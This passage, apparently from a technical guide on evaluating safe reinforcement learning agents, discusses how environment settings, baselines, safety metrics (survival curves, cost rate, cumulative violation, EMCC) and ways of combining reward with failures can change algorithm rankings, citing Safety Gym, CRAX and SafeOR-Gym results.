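| CRPO | 109.9 (21.3) | 186.9 (23.0) | 140.0 (25.0) |
| FOCOPS | 149.4 (24.6) | 177.5 (24.6) | 125.4 (24.2) |

PPOSauté has the best safe result with 4 hazards, CRPO with 7, and FOCOPS with 10, where CRPO narrowly exceeds the cost limit. The best algorithm for this task therefore depends on the number of hazards. These results are for finished policies under a generous cost limit, so they don't show which algorithm would avoid failures during training.

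If hazards are too sparse, a test doesn't measure safety. In another task, a two-legged robot walks along a path with hazard zones. When the gaps between zones were up to 4 metres, the best result within the cost limit came from PPO, a standard algorithm that ignores cost, with a cost of 21.8. When the maximum gap shrank to 2 metres, its cost rose to 36.7, exceeding the limit. An evaluator can detect an environment that is too easy by checking whether an agent with no safety mechanism stays within the limit. Ray and colleagues included such an agent in Safety Gym to confirm that its tasks were not trivially safe.

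Differences in reward between algorithms nearly disappear when hazards are too dense. Ray and colleagues compared two algorithms with Lagrangian penalties, measuring their returns as a percentage of unconstrained PPO's. TRPO-Lagrangian reached 51 per cent and PPO-Lagrangian 35 per cent on the tasks with fewer hazards, but they reached only 15 and 13 per cent on the denser tasks. *CRAX* includes a more extreme case, in which a six-legged robot must walk while keeping four of its feet off the ground. Every algorithm that met the cost limit earned a reward of 0.0 or 0.1, and the one that earned 0.1 was credited with a win in the overall count.

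Adding up results across environments hides the differences between them. On the easiest level of *CRAX*, PPO-Lagrangian tied for the most wins, with two out of eight. On the two harder levels it had none, although it was the only algorithm that met the cost limit in every task there. Its place in a combined ranking therefore depends on how many easy and hard tasks the benchmark includes.

### Baselines that change with the environment

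Changing the competing agents along with the environment can also settle the result in advance. In a 2019 study, Karimpanal and colleagues tested their filter in three environments, against a different set of agents in each.

| Environment | Competing agents | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation grid of 21 × 24 squares | Q-learning, PRQL, OPS-TL, PI-SRL | 10 |
| Island Navigation, a grid with water to avoid | A2C, SARSA, DQN | 15 |
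| Safety Gym goal task with 12 hazards | PPO, PPO-Lagrangian, DDPG | 3 |

The filter was not compared with any method in more than one environment. On the first grid, it was compared with Q-learning, two methods that reuse policies from earlier tasks, and PI-SRL, which explores from a known safe policy. On the second grid, none of the three other methods had a safety mechanism, so the agent with a filter unsurprisingly stepped into the water less often. In the Safety Gym task, the filter was compared with PPO-Lagrangian, which was much safer but learned the task poorly.

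The filter improved safety in every environment, but PPO-Lagrangian was safer in the one where both were tested. Nobody ran PPO-Lagrangian on the two grids, where it might have been safer as well. The researchers had reasons for using different algorithms. Q-learning cannot store a table for continuous positions, and PPO-Lagrangian needs a cost signal, which the filter is designed to do without. But they could still have tested PPO-Lagrangian on the grids. It can handle four moves, and they were already counting collisions and steps into water, which could have served as the cost.

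The evaluator can also test a tabular agent in a continuous environment by dividing the space into squares. This gives the agent a coarse state encoding, which the evaluator should list in the table of starting knowledge. The encoding handicaps the agent, but a result with that handicap explained is more informative than no result. If a missing result is unavoidable, the evaluator should compute any overall ranking only from environments in which every ranked agent was tested.

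### Mapping where the ranking changes

The remedy for most of these problems is to treat the environment as something to vary. A workable procedure is:

1. Choose at least three hazard frequencies and three severities, including the values expected in the intended use. For two simple policies, one bold and one cautious, calculate where they would break even, and place settings on both sides of that point.
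2. Decide which cues the agents receive and whether the layout stays fixed, and repeat some settings with the opposite choice.
3. Add an agent that ignores danger and one that does as little as possible. If the first survives or the second earns nearly as much as the others, change the setting.
4. Run every agent that can run on every setting, with the same version of each agent throughout.
5. Give agents with starting knowledge an accurate version, one that underestimates the danger, one that overestimates it, and one that puts the hazards in the wrong place.
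6. Report the result for each setting, and mark where the order of the agents changes.

For the two fixed policies in the trap bandit, scored by average regret, the report would look like this:

| Cost of a catastrophe | 1% risky worlds | 10% risky worlds | 50% risky worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Always pull | Always pull | Always avoid |
| 1,000 | Always pull | Always avoid | Always avoid |
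| 10,000 | Always avoid | Always avoid | Always avoid |

Readers can find the cell closest to their own application. If they expect one world in ten to be risky, the better strategy depends on whether the penalty for a catastrophe is above or below 400, which they may know enough to judge. A single average over the nine cells would favor avoiding, because the penalty of 10,000 outweighs everything else.

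Testing four versions of each of five agents in nine settings, with 20 runs per combination, takes 3,600 runs. Grids and bandits need only an afternoon of computing. This many runs used to be impractical for simulated robots, but faster simulators have changed that. *CRAX* completed hundreds of runs, with trillions of steps in total, in two weeks on one graphics processor, and estimates that the same work would have taken close to a year on Safety-Gymnasium. Completing all 3,600 runs on physical robots remains impossible. The evaluator can instead test all the settings in simulation first, then use the few real runs on the expected conditions and the nearest setting where the simulated ranking changed.

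## Measuring safety during training

After running the agents in a suitable range of environments, the evaluator has a log of each run with the unsafe steps marked. To compare the agents, the evaluator has to reduce these logs to a few metrics, and the choice of metrics can reverse the ranking.

### Two agents with the same total cost

Suppose two agents each train for four episodes of five steps, with a cost limit of 2 per episode. In their logs, 1 marks an unsafe step and 0 a safe one.

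| | Episode 1 | Episode 2 | Episode 3 | Episode 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady agent | 0 1 0 0 0 | 1 0 0 1 0 | 0 0 1 0 0 | 1 0 0 1 0 |
| Bursty agent | 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 0 | 1 1 1 1 1 | 0 0 1 0 0 |

Both agents take six unsafe steps. The steady agent takes them one at a time, whereas the bursty agent is safe for ten steps and then spends a whole episode in a hazard.

The next table applies seven measures to these logs. In the formulas, cₜ is the cost at step t, N is the number of steps, Cₑ is the total cost of episode e, E is the number of episodes and d is the cost limit. T is the step of the first failure, and τ is a cut-off that the evaluator chooses, here step 20.

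| Measure | Formula | Steady | Bursty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival probability at step 10 | P(T > 10) | 0 | 1 |
| Time to first failure | T | 2 | 11 |
| Restricted mean survival time | E[ min(T, τ) ] | 2 | 11 |
| Failure count | Number of separate unsafe spells | 6 | 2 |
| Cost rate | Σ cₜ / N | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Overshoot per episode | Σ max(Cₑ − d, 0) / E | 0 | 0.75 |
| Longest unsafe spell | Most unsafe steps in a row | 1 | 5 |

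The two agents have equal cost rates, but the bursty agent looks safer on the first four measures and the steady agent on the last two. If an unsafe step destroys the robot, the operator should prefer the bursty agent, which lasts until step 11. If an unsafe step only heats a motor that burns out after three hot steps in a row, the bursty agent burns it out at step 13 and the steady agent never does.

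The failure count depends on whether a long stay in a hazard counts as one failure or several. Counting each uninterrupted stay once suits failures that need one repair however long they last. Counting unsafe steps gives six for any agent that spends six steps in a hazard, whether in one stay or several. Either count grows with the length of the run and doesn't show when the failures happened.

In a one-life run, the steady agent's log would stop at step 2 and the bursty agent's at step 11, leaving almost no data for the last four measures. An evaluator can still work out one-life survival from reset runs by recording when each run first failed, because everything up to the first failure happens in the same way under both rules. The exception is an agent that knows the failure rule and plans around it, since it may be more careful when it has only one life.

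### Survival curves and runs that stop early

Survival probability, the chance that an agent is still operating at a given step, is the natural measure for one-life runs. If every run either fails or reaches the same planned length, the evaluator can estimate it as the fraction of runs that have not failed by that step.

Some runs stop early for other reasons, such as a flat battery or a computer fault. The evaluator then knows that the agent survived up to that step, but not how much longer it would have lasted. Statisticians call such a run censored. Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published a way to handle censored data in 1958, and medical researchers use it for patients who leave a study before it ends. The estimated survival curve is

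S(t) = product of (1 − fᵢ / nᵢ) over all failure times up to t

where fᵢ is the number of runs that fail at the i-th failure time and nᵢ is the number still going just before it. A censored run counts towards nᵢ until it stops and then drops out. Here is the calculation for ten runs with a planned length of 1,000 steps.

| Step | What happens | Runs still going just before | Estimated survival |
|---|---|---|---|
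| 100 | One run fails | 10 | 0.90 |
| 200 | One run stops without a failure | 9 | 0.90 |
| 300 | One run fails | 8 | 0.90 × 7/8 ≈ 0.79 |
| 500 | Two runs stop without a failure | 7 | 0.79 |
| 600 | One run fails | 5 | 0.79 × 4/5 ≈ 0.63 |
| 1,000 | Four runs reach the planned end | 4 | 0.63 |

Treating the three interrupted runs as survivors would give a survival rate of 70 per cent, but this assumes that none of them would have failed later. Leaving them out would give four survivors out of seven, or 57 per cent, but would discard the 1,200 steps they survived. The Kaplan–Meier estimate of 63 per cent uses those steps and assumes only that the interrupted runs were as likely to fail later as the others.

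That assumption can be wrong if, for example, an engineer switched off two robots at step 500 because they had started to wobble. If the evaluator counts both as failures, estimated survival at step 1,000 falls to 45 per cent. The evaluator should therefore give the reason for every early stop, and report both survival estimates if the reason may have been danger.

The time to first failure needs similar care when some runs never fail. The average over the three runs that failed is 333 steps, a figure that ignores the seven that did not. The median does not exist here, because the curve never falls to 50 per cent. Restricted mean survival time avoids both problems by averaging the time survived up to the cut-off, which is the area under the survival curve:

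100 × 1 + 200 × 0.90 + 300 × 0.79 + 400 × 0.63 ≈ 768 steps

The restricted mean also distinguishes early failures from late ones. If half of one agent's runs fail at step 10 and half of another's fail at step 990, both agents have a 50 per cent chance of reaching step 1,000, but their restricted means are 505 and 995 steps.

The choice of cut-off can change which agent ranks higher, so the evaluator should fix it in advance. Suppose one agent fails at step 10 in 30 per cent of runs and never after that, while another has a constant risk of 0.05 per cent per step. With a cut-off of 100 steps, their restricted means are 73 and 98 steps. With a cut-off of 10,000, the means are about 7,000 and 2,000.

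Some algorithms come with a calculated bound on survival. Majumdar, Singh and Soudjani (2026), in *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, train an agent that learns a barrier function alongside its policy. This function gives each state a score, which is at most η at the start, at least ν in every unsafe state, and rises by at most c per step on average. The probability of reaching an unsafe state within τ steps is then at most

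(η + cτ) / ν

With η = 0.01, c = 0.0001 and ν = 1, the probability of failure within 200 steps is at most 3 per cent. For 10,000 steps the formula gives an upper bound of 101 per cent, which guarantees nothing, so a bound of this kind is useful only when stated with the number of steps it covers.

### The case for cost rate

When failures do not end the run, an evaluator can also measure how much of training was unsafe. Early papers on constrained reinforcement learning often compared cost curves by eye and preferred the algorithm with fewer or smaller spikes. Ray and colleagues proposed using the cost rate instead, a choice they defended but called "potentially controversial".

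Ray and colleagues mainly argue that a lower cost rate means fewer unsafe things happened. The rate also allows comparisons between runs of different lengths, which a total does not. It includes every unit of cost, whereas overshoot leaves out all cost below the limit, and they think that equal sums of cost usually carry equal risk. The rate is also easy to compare with the limit, d. If the rate multiplied by the average episode length is no more than d, the average cost per training episode met the limit.

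Algorithms can also rank differently on cost rate over the whole of training than on the safety of their final policies. In Safety Gym, TRPO-Lagrangian's final policies exceeded the cost limit by slightly less than PPO-Lagrangian's, but TRPO-Lagrangian had the higher cost rate, at 26.5 per cent of unpenalised PPO's, compared with 24.5 per cent for PPO-Lagrangian. These gaps are too small to determine which algorithm is safer.

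Ray and colleagues concede that the cost rate has two weaknesses. An agent whose cost swings widely can have the same cost rate as one whose cost is constant, although the unstable agent is clearly less desirable. A very long run can also make early harm look small. An agent that takes 5,000 unsafe steps in its first 100,000 and none afterwards has a cost rate of 0.05 after 100,000 steps but only 0.0005 after ten million, although the harm is the same. An evaluator can avoid this distortion by giving every agent the same number of steps and plotting the cumulative cost as well as the final rate.

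The argument that equal costs carry equal risk holds only if each unsafe step does the same harm regardless of what came before. This assumption is reasonable for knocking over vases, but wrong for a motor that burns out after three steps of overheating.

### Going over the limit

The swings in cost that the cost rate hides are common in algorithms with a Lagrangian penalty. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains why. The standard update adds a fraction of the current violation to the penalty multiplier, so the multiplier is a running total of past violations. Suppose the limit is 25, the fraction is 0.01, and the agent's cost is 45, 45 and 35 in three successive updates. The multiplier grows by 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, from 0 to 0.5. When the cost reaches 25, the multiplier stays at 0.5 and may keep pushing the cost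 down. The multiplier falls only once the cost is below the limit. When it is low enough for the agent to seek reward freely again, the agent may exceed the limit again.

*CRAX* measures the part of these swings that lies above the limit. Its cumulative violation is

(1 / (d × training length)) × ∫ max(C(t) − d, 0) dt

where C(t) is the cost per episode after t steps of training. A value of 0.5 means that, averaged over training, the agent's cost exceeded the limit by half the limit. The measure cannot distinguish a brief large excess from a long small one. An agent that exceeds a limit of 25 by 250 for 1 per cent of training gets the same score, 0.1, as one that exceeds it by 2.5 throughout. When the limit is zero, the formula divides by zero, and the evaluator should use the average cost instead.

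*CRAX* also measures how early an agent earns its reward. This measure, reward efficiency, is the average return over training divided by the best final return of any safe-RL algorithm in the comparison. An agent whose return climbs in a straight line from zero to that best value at the end of training scores 0.5, while one that climbs to it in the first tenth of training and stays there scores 0.95. Because the score is relative, adding a safe-RL algorithm whose final return is 25 per cent higher than the previous best lowers every other score by a fifth.

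On the easiest version of each task, *CRAX* applied both measures to PPO-Lagrangian, FOCOPS, PPO-PID and P3O. PPO-PID is a Lagrangian method that also responds to the size and trend of the current violation, and P3O raises its penalty for as long as the agent exceeds the limit. The ranking by reward efficiency differed from the ranking by final reward. P3O learned fastest, with an average efficiency of 0.59, compared with 0.51 for PPO-Lagrangian and 0.48 for PPO-PID, but it also had the highest cumulative violation on seven of the eight tasks.

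PPO-PID and PPO-Lagrangian finished with similar results, but PPO-PID had less cumulative violation on every task where either exceeded the limit. On a task where a simulated humanoid walks under a speed limit, all four algorithms met the cost limit at the end of training, but only FOCOPS had stayed within it throughout, and FOCOPS barely learned the task. P3O's average excess was larger than the limit itself. On two other tasks, no algorithm ever exceeded the limit, but ordinary PPO also finished within it, so zero cumulative violation on these tasks is not evidence of a good safety mechanism.

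An evaluator has to measure overshoot against the user's limit, since some algorithms change the limit they use during training. The method of Zhang and colleagues starts with a target equal to the agent's current cost and lowers it smoothly to the user's limit. This makes the multiplier more stable but permits violations of the user's limit early in training. An evaluator who measured against the moving target would miss most of them.

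Zhang and colleagues report how often the agent violates the limit, how large the violations are, and the agent's average cost. Their method reduced these by up to 74, 89 and 67 per cent respectively compared with earlier methods. These best-case reductions differ, so one measure cannot replace the others.

### Long unsafe spells

Eckel and colleagues argue that a long violation is usually more harmful than a few brief ones with the same total cost. They add that brief visits to the edge of a hazard teach the agent where the boundary is, while a long stay inside teaches it little. Their measure, expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC), takes five steps to calculate:

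1. Divide training into thirds and choose one, so that later behaviour cannot dilute the early part.
2. In each episode, find the longest unsafe spell and divide it by the length of the episode.
3. In each batch of episodes collected between two updates, keep only the highest of these values.
4. Keep the highest tenth of the batch values.
5. Average what remains.

A score of 1 means that the agent was unsafe throughout the worst episodes, and lower scores are safer. Eckel and colleagues trained five algorithms with three seeds each and averaged the results. The table shows results for SafetyPointCircle1, a task in which a simple robot earns reward by circling. SAC-Lagrangian adds a Lagrangian penalty to SAC, an algorithm that reuses stored experience. WCSAC is a version of SAC-Lagrangian that limits the average cost of the worst half of outcomes.

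| Algorithm | Episodes per batch | Cost rate | EMCC, first third | EMCC, middle third | EMCC, last third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 20 | 0.05 | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 20 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| WCSAC | 1 | 0.18 | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| SAC-LB | 1 | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 1 | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

TRPO-Lagrangian is about twice as safe as SAC-Lagrangian when measured by cost rate, but more dangerous in each third of training when measured by EMCC. SAC-Lagrangian was unsafe more often, but for shorter periods at a time. Both final policies exceeded the cost limit of 25, with average costs per episode of 75 for TRPO-Lagrangian and 182 for SAC-Lagrangian.

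As with the hopping robot, part of this reversal may come from the unequal batches. TRPO-Lagrangian's score uses only the worst episode in every 200, while SAC-Lagrangian's averages the worst 20. Even if the two algorithms behaved identically, TRPO-Lagrangian would usually score higher. This could easily account for the difference of 0.12 in the first third, but the larger gaps later are harder to explain this way.

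WCSAC is a better comparison with SAC-Lagrangian because both use the same batch size. WCSAC's cost rate is much lower (0.18 against 0.33), but its EMCC is higher in every third of training. On the hardest version of Circle2D, CPO and WCSAC had equal cost rates of 0.11, but in the last third CPO's EMCC was 0.20 and WCSAC's was 0.50. CPO used batches of ten, which should have raised its EMCC, so batch size cannot explain why it was lower. The exact sizes of these differences are uncertain, because there were three seeds and no error range for EMCC, but the two measures do seem to capture different things.

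EMCC can also make an unsafe agent look safe. On the second-hardest version of Circle2D, TRPO-Lagrangian again learned to drive straight through the forbidden circle. The final policy spent 9 steps inside, and an episode lasts at most 50 steps, so its EMCC was 9/50 = 0.18. That was the lowest of the five algorithms in the last two thirds of training, even though the agent exceeded the cost limit of 5 in every episode. Eckel and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend reading EMCC alongside the cost curve.

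Evaluators using EMCC should give every algorithm the same number of episodes per batch. If harm depends on a violation's absolute duration, they should also report the number of steps in the longest violation, because ten consecutive unsafe steps score 0.01 in an episode of 1,000 steps and 0.1 in one of 100. Neither figure is useful for a fatal hazard, because the first unsafe step causes all the harm.

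### When the counting starts

All these measures depend on which steps the evaluator includes. In the example with two agents, leaving out the first 30 per cent of training removes steps 1 to 6. The steady agent then has four unsafe steps and the bursty agent still has six. If the bursty agent's bad episode had come first instead of third, the same exclusion would leave it with one unsafe step, and it would look four times as safe as the steady agent.

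In *CSPO*, Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) define violation frequency as the share of training epochs, or rounds of data collection, in which the average episode cost exceeds the limit. They count only epochs after the first 30 per cent of training. They describe the result as a measure of violations "throughout training", but it excludes the early epochs. It does suit their purpose of testing whether an algorithm stays within its limit once it has had time to learn.

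Time to safety is the number of epochs from the start of a violation until the cost is back within the limit. A violation that continues to the end of training has no recovery time, so averaging only the completed recoveries would make an agent that never recovers look better than it is. The Kaplan–Meier method can also account for these unfinished violations, with recovery as the event instead of failure.

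The number of violations left out when counting starts late in training depends on the task. Majumdar and colleagues counted their algorithm's violations during training and noted when 90 per cent of them had occurred.

| Task | Violations during training | Share of training by which 90% had occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 24 | 7% |
| Humanoid | 923 | 21% |
| Walker | 7,289 | 27% |
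| Ant | 105,113 | 53% |
| Hopper | 5,250 | 69% |
| Pendulum | 4,211 | 82% |
| Mountain car | 342 | 82% |

A count that began after the first 30 per cent of training would miss at least nine in ten violations on the first three tasks. On the walker, it would include at most about 730 of the 7,289 violations. Violations were spread more evenly on the last two tasks, so the count would probably miss a smaller share of them.

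Majumdar and colleagues give no such counts for the four competing algorithms because, they say, those algorithms do not allow for a chosen probability of violation. But an evaluator can count visits to unsafe states for any algorithm. Without those counts, the table shows when this algorithm failed but not whether it explored more safely than the others.

Studies also miss early failures when they count failures only in separate evaluation episodes. *CAPSULE* bases all its results on ten such episodes after each training update. This suits comparing successive policies, because each gets the same number of trials, but it leaves out the steps the agent takes to collect its training data, including everything before the first update. The cumulative violation in *CRAX* also comes from evaluated episodes, so it tracks the policy's progress rather than counting every unsafe step.

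An agent that explores at random during training but not during evaluation can fail far more often in training. The epsilon-greedy agent that still failed in about 7 of every 100 episodes on the twelve-square grid would never fail in an evaluation without random moves. On the Ant task, Majumdar and colleagues' agent committed more than 100,000 violations during training, but its finished policy had an average cost of zero in testing.

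Ray and colleagues recommend that a measure of safety during training cover all of the agent's actual experience. That includes evaluation episodes run on a real machine, because a crash during evaluation does as much damage as one during training and, in a one-life test, ends the run.

### A minimum set for each failure rule

No single safety measure is enough for every failure rule, but each rule requires only a few. Every measure should start at the first training step and cover the same number of steps for each agent, unless a failure ends the run.

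| Failure rule | Measures to report |
|---|---|
| One life | Kaplan–Meier survival curve; restricted mean survival time up to the planned length; number of runs that stopped without a failure before that length, with reasons |
| Reset | Failure count, plotted against training steps; time to first failure |
| Count and continue | Cost rate for the whole of training and for each third; longest unsafe spell; overshoot, if the user accepts a limit above zero |
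| Outside guard | Blocked attempts per 1,000 steps; failures that got past the guard, with the measures for whichever rule applies to them |

The evaluator should also publish the step number of every failure so readers can calculate any measure the evaluator left out. Even for the 105,113 violations on the Ant task, this list would take up only about a megabyte.

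## Measuring reward and reading it together with survival

An agent that never leaves the start square scores perfectly on all of these safety measures, so the evaluator must also measure reward. This requires deciding which part of each run to count and how to treat runs that ended in failure.

### Reward while learning and reward afterwards

Online reward is the total reward the agent earns during the run, so mistakes and detours lower it. Final return is the reward the policy earns per episode after learning stops. Suppose two agents on the twelve-square grid never fail. The settled agent takes the top route in every episode. The exploring agent wanders for 21 moves in each of its first 20 episodes, for a return of −10 each time, and takes the middle route from then on.

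| | Settled agent | Exploring agent |
|---|---|---|
| Final return | 4 | 6 |
| Online reward over 100 episodes | 400 | −200 + 80 × 6 = 280 |
| Online reward over 200 episodes | 800 | −200 + 180 × 6 = 880 |

The exploring agent has the higher final return, but it takes 160 episodes to catch up on online reward. Final return is the right measure for a policy that the operator will copy to many machines or use for years. Online reward is the better measure for a single machine that has to do useful work while it learns, which is common when training happens in the real world.

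Dearden, Friedman and Andre (2013) measured performance by online reward in *Model based Bayesian Exploration*, which dates from 1999, because an exploring agent rarely follows its learned policy, or its current exploration policy, for very long. In their 18-state maze, the agent earned 1 for each flag it carried to the goal and lost 10 whenever it entered a trap. Their Bayesian agents added a bonus to each action's estimated value, equal to the expected gain from learning the action's true value. Once an agent is confident that the trap is bad, more information about it would not change any decision, so the bonus is close to zero and the agent stays away.

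Over 10 runs, almost every version of these agents earned more reward than prioritized sweeping, a standard method that does not track its own uncertainty. Dearden and colleagues attribute this to caution, because the Bayesian agents stopped exploring the trap after a few visits. An agent would lose 30 points in three visits, which it could recover by collecting 30 flags. In a one-life run, the first visit would end the run, so an evaluator cannot use these scores to determine which agent would survive longest.

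The trap penalty also means that the score already includes some safety. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) tested on simulated robots and removed the constant bonus that some standard tasks give for every step the robot stays upright, so that the reward would not encode the safety objective. An evaluator who keeps such a bonus and also subtracts a penalty for falling penalizes the same fall twice.

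Reward also needs a reference point. Regret compares an agent with the best policy for the true environment, but when failures are forbidden, the comparison should be with the best policy that doesn't risk one. When the wet square causes a slide 1 per cent of the time, an agent that keeps to the top route earns 4 per episode, while the unrestricted best policy earns 4.92. The agent's regret per episode is 0.92 against that policy and zero against the best safe one.

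*SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of nine industrial planning problems. For the deterministic versions, an optimisation solver provides this kind of reference directly by finding the highest reward possible with every constraint enforced. In one task, the agent decides which of five power generators to run, and its reward is minus the operating cost. The solver's plan cost 197,258, compared with 218,334 for TRPO-Lagrangian (11 per cent more) and 556,101 for P3O (nearly three times as much). Both algorithms kept their constraint violations within the permitted limit. Without the solver's figure, a reader could not tell whether TRPO-Lagrangian had done well or had only beaten a weak competitor.

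### What a failed run is worth

A run that ends in failure has no finished policy, so the evaluator has to decide what reward to give it. Suppose a bold agent survives 60 per cent of its one-life runs and earns 100 in each of those, a cautious agent survives 98 per cent and earns 70, and an idle agent always survives and earns nothing. In a run that fails, an agent earns 50 before the failure.

| Treatment of failed runs | Bold | Cautious | Idle |
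|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 100 | 70 | 0 |
| Score them as zero | 60 | 68.6 | 0 |
| Credit the 50 earned before the failure | 80 | 69.6 | 0 |

Leaving out the failed runs ignores 40 of every 100 bold robots. Scoring them as zero makes sense if the failure destroys what the agent had earned, as when a probe crashes before sending back its data. Crediting them with the 50 they earned makes sense if the failure leaves that reward intact, as when a van breaks down after delivering some of its parcels. The bold agent leads under this last treatment, but the cautious agent would lead if both agents' failed runs had earned less than about 23.

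Crediting earlier reward still treats the loss of the robot as free. With a penalty of P for each failure, the scores are 80 − 0.4P and 69.6 − 0.02P, which are equal when

P = 10.4 / 0.38 ≈ 27

The cautious agent scores highest when the penalty is between 27 and 3,480. Above 3,480 it scores below the idle agent, as the bold agent does once the penalty exceeds 200. An operator may not know the exact penalty to assign to a lost robot but still be sure that it falls between 27 and 3,480, which is enough to choose the cautious agent. The evaluator should therefore publish the range of penalties over which each agent scores highest.

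The average over survivors can also mislead because the survivors may have faced easier conditions. Suppose half of the test worlds are easy and half are hard, and that any agent that survives earns a reward of 110 in an easy world and 50 in a hard one. Out of 100 runs, a bold agent survives all 50 easy ones but only 10 of the hard ones, so its survivors average 100. A cautious agent that survives 50 easy and 48 hard runs averages about 81. The bold agent appears to earn 19 points more, although the two earn the same whenever they survive in the same kind of world. An evaluator who reports what survivors earned should therefore give separate figures for each kind of world.

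### Subtracting a single penalty

Combining reward and failures into one score by subtracting a penalty for each failure assumes that someone can say how much reward a failure should cancel, and that the hundredth failure is as bad as the first. When that amount is known, as with a delivery robot that costs a fixed sum to replace, this is the simplest method and probably the best.

A penalty in the evaluator's score has a different purpose from a penalty in the agent's own reward, which has to be large enough to change what the agent does. Thomas and colleagues worked out how large. In their setting the agent receives −C on every step for ever once it enters an unsafe state. Some states are not unsafe themselves but lead to an unsafe one whatever the agent does, like the position of a car that is already too close to a pedestrian to stop. If that takes at most H steps, the best policy always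 avoids danger as long as

C > (r_max − r_min) / γᴴ − r_max

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest rewards per step and γ is the discount factor. The formula compares the worst safe life with the best doomed one. The doomed agent might collect r_max on each of its last H steps, while the safe agent might have to accept r_min for ever, and the penalty has to make the doomed life worse.

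With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, C must exceed 0.11 if H is 10, and 1.73 if H is 100. The discounted sums of these penalties over all future steps are about 11 and 173. The second penalty must be 16 times as large, although the crash is no worse, because the agent has to give up reward much earlier to avoid it. A penalty that trains a safe policy is therefore not an estimate of how bad a failure is, and the evaluator should not copy it into the score.

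The result assumes that the environment is deterministic, and it describes the best policy rather than the learning process. The algorithm built on it, SMBPO, uses a learned model to predict a few steps ahead, but it collects its first data with random actions, so it can fail before it has a model. Ray and colleagues object similarly to fixed penalties in general, because even a penalty that eventually leads to a safe policy does not require safety during training.

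### Putting safety first and reward second

The usual alternative to penalizing failures is to set a minimum standard of safety and compare rewards only among the agents that meet it. For Safety Gym, Ray and colleagues rank every agent that exceeds the cost limit below every agent that stays within it. Among agents that stay within it and have trained for the same number of steps, one dominates another if it has a higher return or a lower cost rate and is at least as good on the other measure.

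The comparison of algorithms across all 18 environments uses average scores measured relative to PPO. A violation of 0.5 means the finished policies exceeded the cost limit by half as much as PPO's did. Like PPO, plain TRPO ignores cost.

| Algorithm | Return | Violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
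| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |

CPO's return was more than three times PPO-Lagrangian's, but its policies went well over the limit, so it ranks below both Lagrangian algorithms. TRPO-Lagrangian has a higher return than PPO-Lagrangian but also a higher cost rate, so neither dominates the other.

If the score is the return minus a penalty of w times the violation, the winner depends on w. TRPO wins when w is below 0.58, CPO when it is between 0.58 and 0.79, and TRPO-Lagrangian when it is above 0.79. The safety-first rule doesn't need w, but it does need a limit on the violation. It also needs a tolerance, because none of the five algorithms has a violation of exactly zero. Ray and colleagues accept an average within noise of zero, so both Lagrangian algorithms qualify. With a tolerance of 0.02, only TRPO-Lagrangian would.

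The rule assumes that safety beyond the limit is worth little. Ray and colleagues defend this by arguing that a safety requirement can generally be satisfied, and that going further doesn't make the system meaningfully safer. This is plausible for heat in a motor but harder to accept for the probability of killing someone, where 1 per cent is clearly better than 2 per cent even if both are under the limit.

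In the example with three agents, a rule that requires 95 per cent survival and then ranks by reward puts the cautious agent first. If the rule requires 99 per cent, the idle agent wins because no other agent qualifies. The idle agent also wins if the evaluator ranks by survival and uses reward only to break ties. The evaluator therefore has to set the required level of survival based on the intended use, before anyone has seen the results.

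If failures during training are forbidden, the first step of the comparison should test whether the agent survived training. Safety Gym's rule first checks the finished policy against the limit and considers training only afterwards, through the cost rate. Under that rule, an agent could crash thousands of times in training, finish with a safe policy and still rank above one that never crashed in training but ended slightly over the limit.

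### Keeping every agent that no other agent beats

A Pareto comparison doesn't require setting a penalty for failures or a limit on them. It eliminates an agent only if another is at least as good on both reward and survival and better on one of them. This makes it the hardest method to dispute, but it often leaves more than one agent. The bold, cautious and idle agents all remain because, in any pair of them, one has more reward and the other has better survival.

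Ramanujam and colleagues start with this comparison and then choose among the remaining algorithms with a weighted score:

S = α R − (1 − α) C

Here R and C are the reward and the constraint violation, each rescaled from 0 to 1 within the environment. The weight α is 0 for a user who cares only about safety and 1 for a user who cares only about reward. They calculate S for 101 evenly spaced values of α, and the best algorithm is the one that wins for the most values. They warn that rescaling can shrink large differences in violation and so favour algorithms with high rewards.

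One of their tasks shows how much that warning matters. The agent runs three compressors in a plant that separates air into its gases, and must meet demand and schedule maintenance. The reward is minus the money spent, and the limit on violations is 25. Results from three of the eight algorithms tested are enough to show the problem.

| Algorithm | Reward | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | −1,273 | 20 |
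| FOCOPS | −1,143 | 616 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | −274 | 11,461 |

Of the eight algorithms, only TRPO-Lagrangian stayed within the limit, so Safety Gym's rule would rank it first. The weighted score instead favours SAC-Lagrangian and a close relative with identical results, both with violations 458 times the limit. If the rescaling covers all eight algorithms, SAC-Lagrangian ranks first for 40 of the 101 weights, TRPO-Lagrangian for 36 and FOCOPS for 25.

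The reason is that the worst violation in the comparison is set to 1 on the scale. FOCOPS exceeded the limit by a factor of 25, but its rescaled violation is only 0.05. Adding an uncompetitive ninth algorithm with a violation of 100,000 would shrink every other violation further, and SAC-Lagrangian would then win for about 85 per cent of the weights, even though its own results would be the same. If the evaluator instead divides each violation by the limit of 25, TRPO-Lagrangian wins for 100 of the 101 weights, and SAC-Lagrangian wins only when safety has zero weight.

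SAC-Lagrangian may even have been close to idle. A plant that produces nothing spends nothing on electricity, and in this task unmet demand counts as a violation rather than as lost reward. An idle agent can therefore be unsafe, so an evaluator who includes one should measure its violations instead of assuming they are zero.

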